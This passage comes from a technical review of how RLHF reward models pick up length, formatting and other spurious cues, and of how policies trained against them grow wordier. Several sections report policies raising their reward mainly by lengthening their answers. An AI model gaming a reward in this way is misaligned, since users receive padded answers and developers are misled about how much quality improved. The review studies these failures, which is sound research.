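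A test on held-out comparisons from the same source won't reveal the problem either. In the worked example, the model that uses length would match about 63% of the annotators' held-out choices, slightly more than the 62% for the model that ignores it. Both figures are well below the shares in the table because annotators often pick the worse of two answers that are close in quality. Tien and colleagues found an extreme version of this. They fitted a reward to 52,326 preferences for each of three robot tasks, and the rewards matched between 92.8% and 97.6% of held-out preferences. Yet a robot trained on the learned reward for scratching an itch succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward. The failure came from the learned reward and not from the robot's training, because the learned reward scored the failing robot's behaviour higher than the successful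 one's.

All of this takes the features as fixed, and a neural network can use extra data to learn better ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model the trade-off as a choice of the cheapest description of the data:

total cost = complexity of the model + N × average prediction loss

With few examples (small N), the complexity term dominates, and a crude shortcut gives the lowest total loss. As N grows, prediction loss matters more, and a complicated feature gives a lower total if it predicts better.

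They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into small and large numbers. When colour was easier to learn but less reliable than shape, networks relied on colour at first and switched to shape once they had enough data. A second version added watermarks that were harder to learn than shape but predicted the label better. With more data, networks switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

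More data can therefore remove a shortcut if the sound feature predicts better without it. This could happen in a reward model if extra comparisons taught it to judge correctness more accurately, making its estimate of quality less noisy. But as long as some noise remains, length still improves its predictions, so a bigger dataset of the same kind would not train it to stop using length. Marty and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, but they suggest that pretraining makes complicated features easier to learn, which should help reward models built on language models.

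### Easy features come first

Length can also gain weight temporarily, even when its final weight would be zero. At the start of training w is zero, so the second term of the average push is zero and the push is (β/2)m. Every feature in which winners lead therefore starts gaining weight immediately, in proportion to the lead. The second term, which uses S to correct for correlated features, takes effect only as the weights grow.

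In the exact-quality version of the worked example, if training follows the average push in small steps, the weight on length climbs to 0.24 before falling back to zero. At that peak, the weight on quality is 0.61. A developer who stopped training there would have a reward model that rewards length, even though the annotators were indifferent to it and the quality feature was perfect. A penalty on large weights also leaves some weight on length, for a similar reason.

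Larger networks seem to learn in a similar order. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and later more complex patterns. Early in training, language models' predictions reflect how common each word is. The paper cautions that the reason is unsettled, since networks may simply learn the most frequent patterns in their data first.

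Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, watched this happen in an image classifier. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. The network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. They also derive a condition, for a simplified network, under which the spurious feature dominates at first:

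strength of spurious feature × (2α − 1) > strength of causal feature

where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. While this phase lasts, the network gets the typical examples right and the exceptions wrong.

If the same condition held for preferences, the HH figure of 58% would make 2α − 1 equal to 0.16, and length would have to be more than six times as strong a feature as quality to dominate early in training. Fazla and Hashemi leave "strength" as an unknown, so nobody can say whether length is that strong. It may well be on questions where correctness is hard to judge, since length is much easier to pick up. Neither they nor Marty and colleagues experimented on a reward model for text. To find out, researchers could save checkpoints while a reward model trains and test each one on answers that vary length and correctness separately.

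## What observational preferences can teach, and what happens when the correlation breaks

A reward model can predict recorded choices well and still be wrong about how people would choose if one thing about a response changed and the rest stayed the same. For example, it might wrongly predict whether the annotator would still have picked the long answer about boiling eggs without its heading, or without the tips. This is a causal question, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the statistics of medical trials to work out when it can be answered from recorded preferences.

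### Choices as outcomes of a treatment

In a drug trial, each patient gets either the drug or a placebo, and nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient under the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data the same way. The prompt and the two responses, (x, y, y′), are the treatment, and the person's choice L is the outcome. Each person has a *potential outcome* L(x; y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses they could have been shown. The dataset contains only one or a few of these for each person, and the reward model has to estimate the rest.

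Three assumptions are enough to make this possible. *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the one the person makes when shown exactly this prompt and this pair. It fails if a phone screen cuts off the long egg answer after its first paragraph, because the dataset contains the full answer, which the annotator never judged.

*Unconfoundedness* means that the pair a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose. Random assignment guarantees it. Letting people write their own prompts can violate it, as with the medical experts who ask about niche topics and also like jargon. If datasets recorded expertise, developers could make comparisons among people with similar expertise, but datasets usually don't record it.

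*Positivity* means that every prompt and pair has some chance of appearing in the data. When all three assumptions hold,

E[ L(x; y, y′) ] = E[ L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ ]

The left side is how people in general would choose if shown this pair. The right side is how the people who actually saw it chose, which we can estimate from the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice probability also determines the difference between the two rewards.

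Positivity in this form is unrealistic for text, because there are far too many possible answers for each to turn up. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the requirement to the features of texts instead. Suppose a list of features, such as topic, correctness, completeness and length, captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Choices between old answers are then evidence about new answers with the same features. It is enough for every combination of features to have some chance of appearing, a condition they call *latent positivity*.

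Complete answers tend to be long, so answers that are both complete and short are rare. If a dataset had none, nobody could tell from it whether annotators liked completeness or length. A reward model trained on it would have no sound basis for scoring a complete one-sentence answer. The same problem arises with tone if every question about work gets a formal answer and every casual question gets a casual one.

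The list of features also has to be complete. If it leaves out a feature that affects preference, features that correlate with the missing one will appear to have some of its effect, much as length did when the reward model had only a noisy estimate of quality. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since data from several settings can sometimes identify causes under weaker ones.

### Two good qualities that rarely conflict

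Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations are possible but rare. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as

r = ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction-following

and labelled the response with the higher reward as the winner, breaking ties at random. The reward model received only the texts and the labels. It was a small network on top of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which they kept frozen.

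The experiment used four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, with pairs selected so that the sets differed in how strongly a response's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in instruction-following. Each reward model was then tested on two sets of new pairs. The first had the same correlation as the model's training set. In the second, one response was always more truthful and the other always followed instructions better, and the correlation was −0.8.

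| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs | Expected share of conflicting pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

The last column comes from their formula for the share of pairs in which the two qualities favor different responses. For normally distributed differences, that share is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The shortage of these conflicting pairs explains most of what went wrong. When one response is better on both qualities, it wins under any positive weights in the true reward, so the pair gives no information about the weights. Only conflicting pairs show how much each quality matters, and at a correlation of 0.9, about 2,150 of 15,000 pairs would conflict.

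Conflicting pairs are also harder in themselves, because the two differences partly cancel and leave a smaller gap in reward. Even the model trained on uncorrelated qualities did 4.8 points worse on them than on familiar pairs. The damage from the training correlation is therefore the drop in accuracy on conflicting pairs from 64.5% to 57.8%, not the whole gap between familiar and conflicting pairs. Accuracy on familiar pairs fell by only 1.7 points, so a developer who tested only those would hardly notice a problem. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what ordinary use of the dataset would give.

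Positivity still holds in all four training sets, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the failure as statistical. Unlimited data would include enough conflicting pairs for the model to learn the weights. This case is therefore more hopeful than the one in which a noisy quality feature leaves a lasting weight on length.

The experiment shows that a reward model can misjudge how much each of two qualities contributes to the reward when they usually occur together. Both qualities did determine the reward, so neither was spurious, and the experiment didn't manipulate length. The same error should occur when one of the two is length, but we can't estimate its size from these results.

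A broken correlation doesn't always do visible harm. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted artificial cues in 10% or 90% of the training data for three kinds of task. They used DPO and two other methods to train Llama models of three sizes, producing 162 policies, not reward models. Accuracy often fell when 90% of the data contained the cues, but in mathematics it mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly for DPO.

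The difference probably depends on how much following the cue worsens the answer. In one mathematics task, correct solutions always contained a common word such as "the" or "number", which a policy can add to every solution without introducing errors. Accuracy fell much further in a document task where every preferred answer was "no answer", because a policy that learns this cue stops answering. Padding falls between these cases because it may waste the reader's time while leaving the answer correct, and a test of correctness alone would miss that.

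### Labellers with different aims

The second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concerns the people who choose between responses. Anthropic's HH dataset has two parts. In one, labellers wrote requests for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour and compared the responses for harmfulness, and the dataset treats the less harmful response as preferred. The labeller's aim therefore always matches the type of prompt, so the original data can't show how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge responses to a harmful request.

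Siththaranjan and colleagues had extended the dataset with synthetic labels for the missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build six training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the aim matched the prompt type ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%.

They compared three designs, all of which received the labeller's aim as an input. The *base* model appends the aim to a frozen language model's representation of the text and feeds both into one network. The *multihead* model computes a shared representation of the text without using the aim, then passes it to one of two scoring heads, one for each aim. The *adversarial* model adds a network that learns to predict the aim from the shared representation, while training alters the representation to make that prediction fail. This is meant to remove traces of the prompt type that don't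 affect preference.

Each cell gives accuracy on mismatched test pairs, then on matched ones.

| Aim matches prompt type in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 / 60.9 | 62.9 / 66.0 | 63.7 / 66.3 |
| 60% | 59.6 / 61.3 | 62.4 / 67.0 | 63.0 / 67.3 |
| 70% | 58.4 / 62.5 | 60.6 / 67.2 | 62.3 / 67.6 |
| 80% | 56.7 / 63.7 | 58.6 / 67.6 | 61.3 / 67.9 |
| 90% | 55.9 / 64.2 | 56.3 / 67.9 | 58.9 / 68.4 |
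| 100% | 54.9 / 64.1 | 53.8 / 67.9 | 53.5 / 68.4 |

As the match becomes tighter, the models get better on matched pairs and worse on mismatched ones. With a perfect match, all three are only slightly better than chance on mismatched pairs. The adversarial design does worst, so its architecture doesn't make up for the comparisons missing from the training data.

Even a few such comparisons can help substantially, though. When 10% of the training pairs were mismatched, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points on mismatched test pairs, more than half its gain from complete mixing. The base model gained only 1.0 point.

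All three designs depend on knowing each labeller's aim, which ordinary datasets don't record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to briefly explain their choices, or inferring their aims from other information about them. They also recommend collecting pairs that differ in one feature at a time. This experiment didn't manipulate length either, but it is still relevant because someone who wants a quick answer and someone who wants a tutorial will probably write different prompts and prefer different lengths.

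### Setting style against correctness

*RM-Bench* does vary length and formatting. It has about 1,300 prompts across chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right answer and a wrong one. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For code and mathematics, each pair is a correct and an incorrect solution chosen from several that GPT-4o generated. For safety, the wrong answers either comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

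Every answer then comes in three styles: detailed with Markdown, detailed in plain text, and a short summary. Comparing each style of right answer with each style of wrong answer gives nine combinations. In the *normal* condition, both answers have the same style. In the *easy* condition the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the *hard* condition the wrong answer does.

One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

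Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, ran the benchmark on seven more recent or widely used reward models. The table combines some of their results with some from 2024.

| Reward model | Measured by | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | *RM-Bench* | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | *RM-Bench* | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | *RM-Bench* | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
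| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Sun and colleagues | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Sun and colleagues | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Sun and colleagues | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Sun and colleagues | 87.6% | 68.2% | 39.1% |

A hard score near 50% means that the advantage of being right and the advantage of the more elaborate style roughly cancel. *RM-Bench* compares the hard scores with random guessing, but a model that guessed would score 50% in all three conditions, and these models don't.

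By a rough calculation, a more elaborate style raises the Skywork model's scores about as much as correctness does. If the right answer's lead in score varies normally from pair to pair, the average lead is 0.67 standard deviations when the styles match, 1.23 when the right answer has the more elaborate style, and −0.09 when the wrong answer does.

The six Llama-based models that Sun and colleagues tested had normal scores between 73.3% and 75.8%, but their hard scores ranged from 33.9% to 53.7%. Reward models that judge answers in the same style about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much they reward style. SOLAR scores higher on the hard condition than on the easy one, which suggests it favours plainer or shorter answers.

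The easy scores are partly due to formatting. When Sun and colleagues suppressed a few internal features that respond to Markdown, hard accuracy in the six Llama-based models rose by 7.3 points on average, while easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and normal accuracy by only 1.0.

An average over the whole benchmark hides large differences between subjects. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, broke down the hard scores of five reward models:

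| Reward model | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 48.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% | 44.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% | 50.9% |
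| Mean | 26.1% | 32.4% | 40.9% | 84.7% | 52.5% |

The overall mean of 52.5% isn't comparable with the hard scores from 2024, most of which are lower, because Liu and colleagues counted every pair equally, while *RM-Bench* counted each subject equally. A third of the prompts are about safety, where a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer. Counting each subject equally here lowers the mean to 46.0% and InternLM2-7B's score from 58.3% to 46.9%, close to its 2024 score of 45.1%.

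Reward models do worst on chat, where length also varies most. The short correct chat answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average more than 400. In code, even the short answers average about 500 tokens, so the hard condition tests the effect of length much less there. Errors in chat answers can also be as small as a single word, so length may not fully explain the poor result.

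Shortening an answer usually also removes information. Depending on the error, someone might reasonably prefer a useful 400-token answer with one small mistake to a correct 40-token summary. Removing Markdown isolates style much better because the text stays the same. The hard condition includes both kinds of comparison, so its score doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

The models in the two 2026 papers have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and each outputs a single score. The papers' results may not hold for the much larger generative reward models that some developers now use.

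*reWordBench* (2025) edits the text of an older benchmark, RewardBench, in ways that should preserve its meaning or at least the ranking of the two responses. The edits include paraphrasing, and some target code, mathematics or safety prompts. The top models on RewardBench all proved brittle under these edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the drops in accuracy as large even when the edits were minor.

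Because the edits come from the experimenters, a drop shows that the score depends on something that shouldn't matter. It doesn't show which feature was responsible, and it provides little evidence about length in particular. *reWordBench* used machine-learning models to make some of the edits. The results looked reasonable in small manual checks, but a few paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

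### Votes for the shorter answer

Liu and colleagues also built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from real votes, without rewriting any answers. They started with 140,000 conversations that Arena had released and kept the single-turn English ones that had a clear winner and didn't involve code. They then looked for pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

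The same five reward models picked the voter's choice in 32.8% of pairs on average. RM-Mistral-7B scored 20.3%, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B 22.9%, GRM-Llama3.1-8B 34.1%, GRM-Llama3.2-3B 36.2% and InternLM2-7B 50.7%.

These scores are so low partly because of how the set selects its pairs. Suppose that 69 of 100 voters prefer the long egg answer. Only the 31 votes for the short answer could enter the set. A reward model that correctly scored the long answer higher would get all 31 wrong. So a score below 50% doesn't prove that a reward model overvalues length, because some of its errors will be cases where the voter was in the minority.

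A model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%, so the set can't separate good judgement from a bias against length. A matching set of pairs in which the longer answer won would help with both problems. Differences between models are more informative because all five were scored on the same pairs. The 30-point gap between RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B must come from the models, although part of it could reflect differences in how they judge content.

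### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also learn things about a dataset that have no meaning outside it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these by training the same model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Their measure of memorisation is

average P(recorded choice), trained with the pair − average P(recorded choice), trained without it

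Suppose an annotator chose the short egg answer. If models trained on that row give the choice a probability of 0.9 and models trained without it give 0.3, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. The models had to learn this choice as an individual case because the rest of the data favoured the other answer.

They did this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 pairs with answers from 21 language models. Community has 137,000 pairs, and in each conversation turn a single model wrote all the candidate answers. They described every response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and agreement with the user, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to memorisation.

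In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote an answer was one of the strongest influences. The reward model never received that model's name, but it could pick up each model's style. It favoured answers from certain models, largely the same ones that people favoured. When people preferred the other answer to one from a favoured model, the reward model often got the pair wrong unless it had trained on that pair.

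A reward model can reasonably favour the style of strong models as long as those models write better answers. This stops working when a weaker model learns to imitate the style, or when a new model writes good answers in a different style. Held-out PRISM pairs don't test either case, because their answers come from the same 21 models as the training pairs.

In Community, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed but, unlike other users, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. The recruitment wave presumably has no effect on what makes an answer good, but it can be related to both users' prompts and their choices. Unconfoundedness assumes that there is no such hidden link between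 users and data.

Length followed a similar pattern to model identity. Reward models tended to predict that the longer or more complex answer would win, even on pairs they hadn't trained on, and they had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the chosen answers in the most heavily memorised pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. High accuracy on the training data can therefore hide a preference for length that reappears on new pairs.

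The models also memorised many pairs in which users had a strong preference, although these might seem the easiest to learn from general rules. The training loss for PRISM included preference strength, which may partly explain this, but the same pattern appeared with Community, whose loss did not include it.

Verhoeven and colleagues present these results as associations. Their estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs. A smaller repeat with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

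### How far an accuracy score can be trusted

Surface patterns can predict the preferred answer in test sets too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose simple patterns in RewardBench 2, then checked statistically which ones were predictive. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, most of the strongest patterns involved length or formatting in the rejected answers. A reward model that penalized long answers could do well on that part without judging relevance.

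In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. This correlation is less worrying because refusing is often what makes a safety answer right, but a reward model could still learn to reward the apology without learning why the refusal was right. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived the checks. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward models on this benchmark, so their results show which shortcuts are available but not which ones models use.

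High hard accuracy on *RM-Bench* can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the preference for Markdown more crudely, by subtracting the average difference between a reward model's internal activations on formatted and plain text. This raised the Skywork model's hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, but easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and normal accuracy from 74.9% to 54.0%. The edited model strongly preferred plain answers and had lost most of its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Anyone who reports hard accuracy should therefore report easy and normal accuracy too.

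Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which matters in reinforcement learning. In the Schrödinger example, the true sentence scores 0.01 higher than the equally short false one and 0.18 lower than the longer false one, but accuracy weights both comparisons equally.

There is limited evidence that these scores predict how well a policy will perform. *RM-Bench* examined four reward models trained on different preference datasets and the policies that other researchers had trained against them. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. In chat, reward models with higher hard accuracy also produced policies that lost less when the evaluation controlled for style. Both results are based on only four reward models, so adding a few more could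 easily change either one.

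## Length: what reward models pay for and what policies learn

Showing that a reward model's bias toward long answers makes a policy wordier requires measuring both the bias and the policy's answer length, because the bias can exist before any policy has trained against the reward model, and a policy can grow wordier for unrelated reasons. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured both in the same set of experiments. Researchers already knew that RLHF lengthened answers, but most had dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm.

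### Reward models in 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer labelled as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies and involves no human judgement. A language model wrote both replies in each pair under different instructions. For example, the instructions for one reply might include a request to be unhelpful, and the other reply would be labelled as preferred.

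| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For the correlations, they drew eight answers to each prompt, correlated score with length within each group of eight, and averaged the results.

A correlation of 0.72 shows that length affects the score more than other factors do, but the effect could still be small. A reward model that had learned only a slight preference for length, just enough to match a 56% majority, could have a correlation near 1. The WebGPT model may have been close to this, since it picked the preferred answer only six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer one.

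To see what the models had learned besides length, Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by dropping pairs until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to −0.13 and accuracy to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, which could lower accuracy by itself. But on Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 while accuracy was still 61.9%, so that reward model had learned something besides length.

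After balancing, the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62, although the linear analysis of reward-model weights would predict a negative weight on length if better answers tend to be longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs dominate training. They tracked every training pair over several passes through the data and recorded the average gap between its two scores. Most gaps stayed near zero. When the model made a strong prediction, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of its confident mistakes were pairs in which the shorter answer was labelled better. The longer replies among the eight may also have been more helpful, in which case some correlation would remain however the training data were balanced.

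The sign of the correlation between length and reward depends on what people were asked to judge. A reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are both short and harmless. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used the HH dataset, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, and found weaker positive correlations: 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca.

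### Policies in 2023

To see what policies learn from these reward models, Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy against each of their three helpfulness models. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Answers became longer in every setting.

They then asked how much of the rise in reward would remain if answers had stayed the same length. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores only within buckets:

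gain at equal length = sum over buckets of (share of answers in the bucket) × (average score after − average score before)

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

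On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement came from moving to longer answers. Length accounted for less of the improvement on Stack because answers there started near the 256-token limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because the policy's answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept answers shorter. In that analysis, the share at equal length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The rest was not necessarily padding, because the method attributes to length everything that comes with it, including extra information that readers wanted.

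Their next experiment removed the learned reward altogether. They trained policies on

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens and takes no account of what it says. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A set of language-model judges, meant to simulate human annotators, then compared the results with the untrained policy's answers. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

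| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length as the only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Using token count as the reward worked about as well as using a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from a policy not trained on length gave longer text than training on length did, and the judges did not clearly prefer it. Training on length must therefore have improved something besides length.

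Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the reference policy, so a policy penalized for improbable text has to lengthen its answers in a more natural way, such as describing things more fully. The results on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation, since without the penalty answers got even longer and the advantage mostly disappeared. On Stack, the penalty made no difference.

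They also tried to keep answers from growing longer during PPO by raising the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, penalizing length, and leaving long answers out of training. On WebGPT, three of these changes cut the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. But every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the untrained policy, and each earned less reward than ordinary PPO. Penalizing length stopped the reward from rising at all in two of the three settings, as did leaving out long answers.

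Changing the reward model could do more. The policy trained against the balanced Stack model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. Training against the harmlessness model with the same algorithm didn't lengthen answers either. These two runs are the best evidence from the period that the growth came mainly from the reward models rather than from PPO. DPO, which has no separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

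However, a reward model's correlation with length poorly predicts how much longer a policy's answers will become. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the Alpaca reward model had the weakest correlation of the three, yet the Alpaca policy's answers grew by about 35%. The BLOOMZ reward model had the strongest correlation, but the BLOOMZ policy's answers grew by 5% or less.

Shen and colleagues also trained policies with and without a KL penalty to summarise Reddit posts. The summaries were more than four times as long without the penalty, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% to 42%. So the same reward can lead to very different lengths, depending on how far the policy can move from the model it started as.

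### Newer reward models can penalise length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. One model dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are recent. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

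For each problem, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated solutions until the experimenters had a correct one and an incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The Llama model then rewrote the correct solution to be two or three times as long while keeping the answer, which raised its average to 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and with the verbose correct one. A reward model that scored only correctness would choose the correct solution equally often in both tests.

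| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the verbose correct answer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 84% in the second test reflects the extra words. The four recent models could tell them apart, but did so less often when the correct solution was verbose. The AllenAI model preferred the incorrect solution in 19% of comparisons in the first test and 44% in the second. If the correct solution's lead in score is normally distributed with the same spread in both tests, verbosity removed about four-fifths of the average lead.

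The deduction for verbosity was too large, because it often outweighed the credit for a correct answer. Some deduction is reasonable, since someone might prefer 171 words to 477 for a school problem.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to stop reward models from favouring long answers. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training data. The Llama model may also have introduced mistakes while expanding its solutions. A reward model that can follow the mathematics would score those solutions lower, while DeBERTa would miss the mistakes, which would produce much the same pattern. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions recovered to 75.5% when Fein and colleagues removed a single length-related direction from its internal activations. Removing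 that direction probably wouldn't have eliminated the penalty for scattered mistakes.

### Why measurements of the same model disagree

Sun and colleagues also ran the AllenAI model on *RM-Bench*, where it looked strongly biased in favour of elaborate answers. The two tests differ in subject and in what the extra length consists of. But even within the work of Fein and colleagues, the direction of the bias depends on how it is measured.

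| Reward model | Correlation across prompts, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | Correlation within prompts, GSM8K | Effect of verbose rewriting, GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 | −13.9 |
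| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 | −25.0 |

The first column pools answers to many prompts and correlates ranks. The next two correlate the raw values of score and length among 64 answers that Fein and colleagues generated for each prompt. Different answers explain only some of the disagreement between the columns. Even on the same AlpacaEval answers, Fein and colleagues found that the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when they pooled the prompts and 0.10 within prompts.

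One reward model can produce all three results. Suppose it adds 1 for each useful point in an answer, subtracts 1 for every 100 words, and adds 2 if the answer is about tax law.

| Prompt | Words | Useful points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Boiling an egg | 200 | 3 | 1 |
| Boiling an egg | 300 | 3 | 0 |
| Tax law | 500 | 5 | 2 |
| Tax law | 600 | 7 | 3 |
| Tax law | 700 | 7 | 2 |

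Across all six answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.84. Within each prompt it is exactly zero, because the medium answer scores highest and the other two tie. Padding the 100-word egg answer to 200 words without adding anything useful lowers its score from 0 to −1. The overall correlation suggests that the model rewards length, and the within-prompt correlation suggests that length has no effect. Only the padding test measures what extra words do to the score, which is to lower it.

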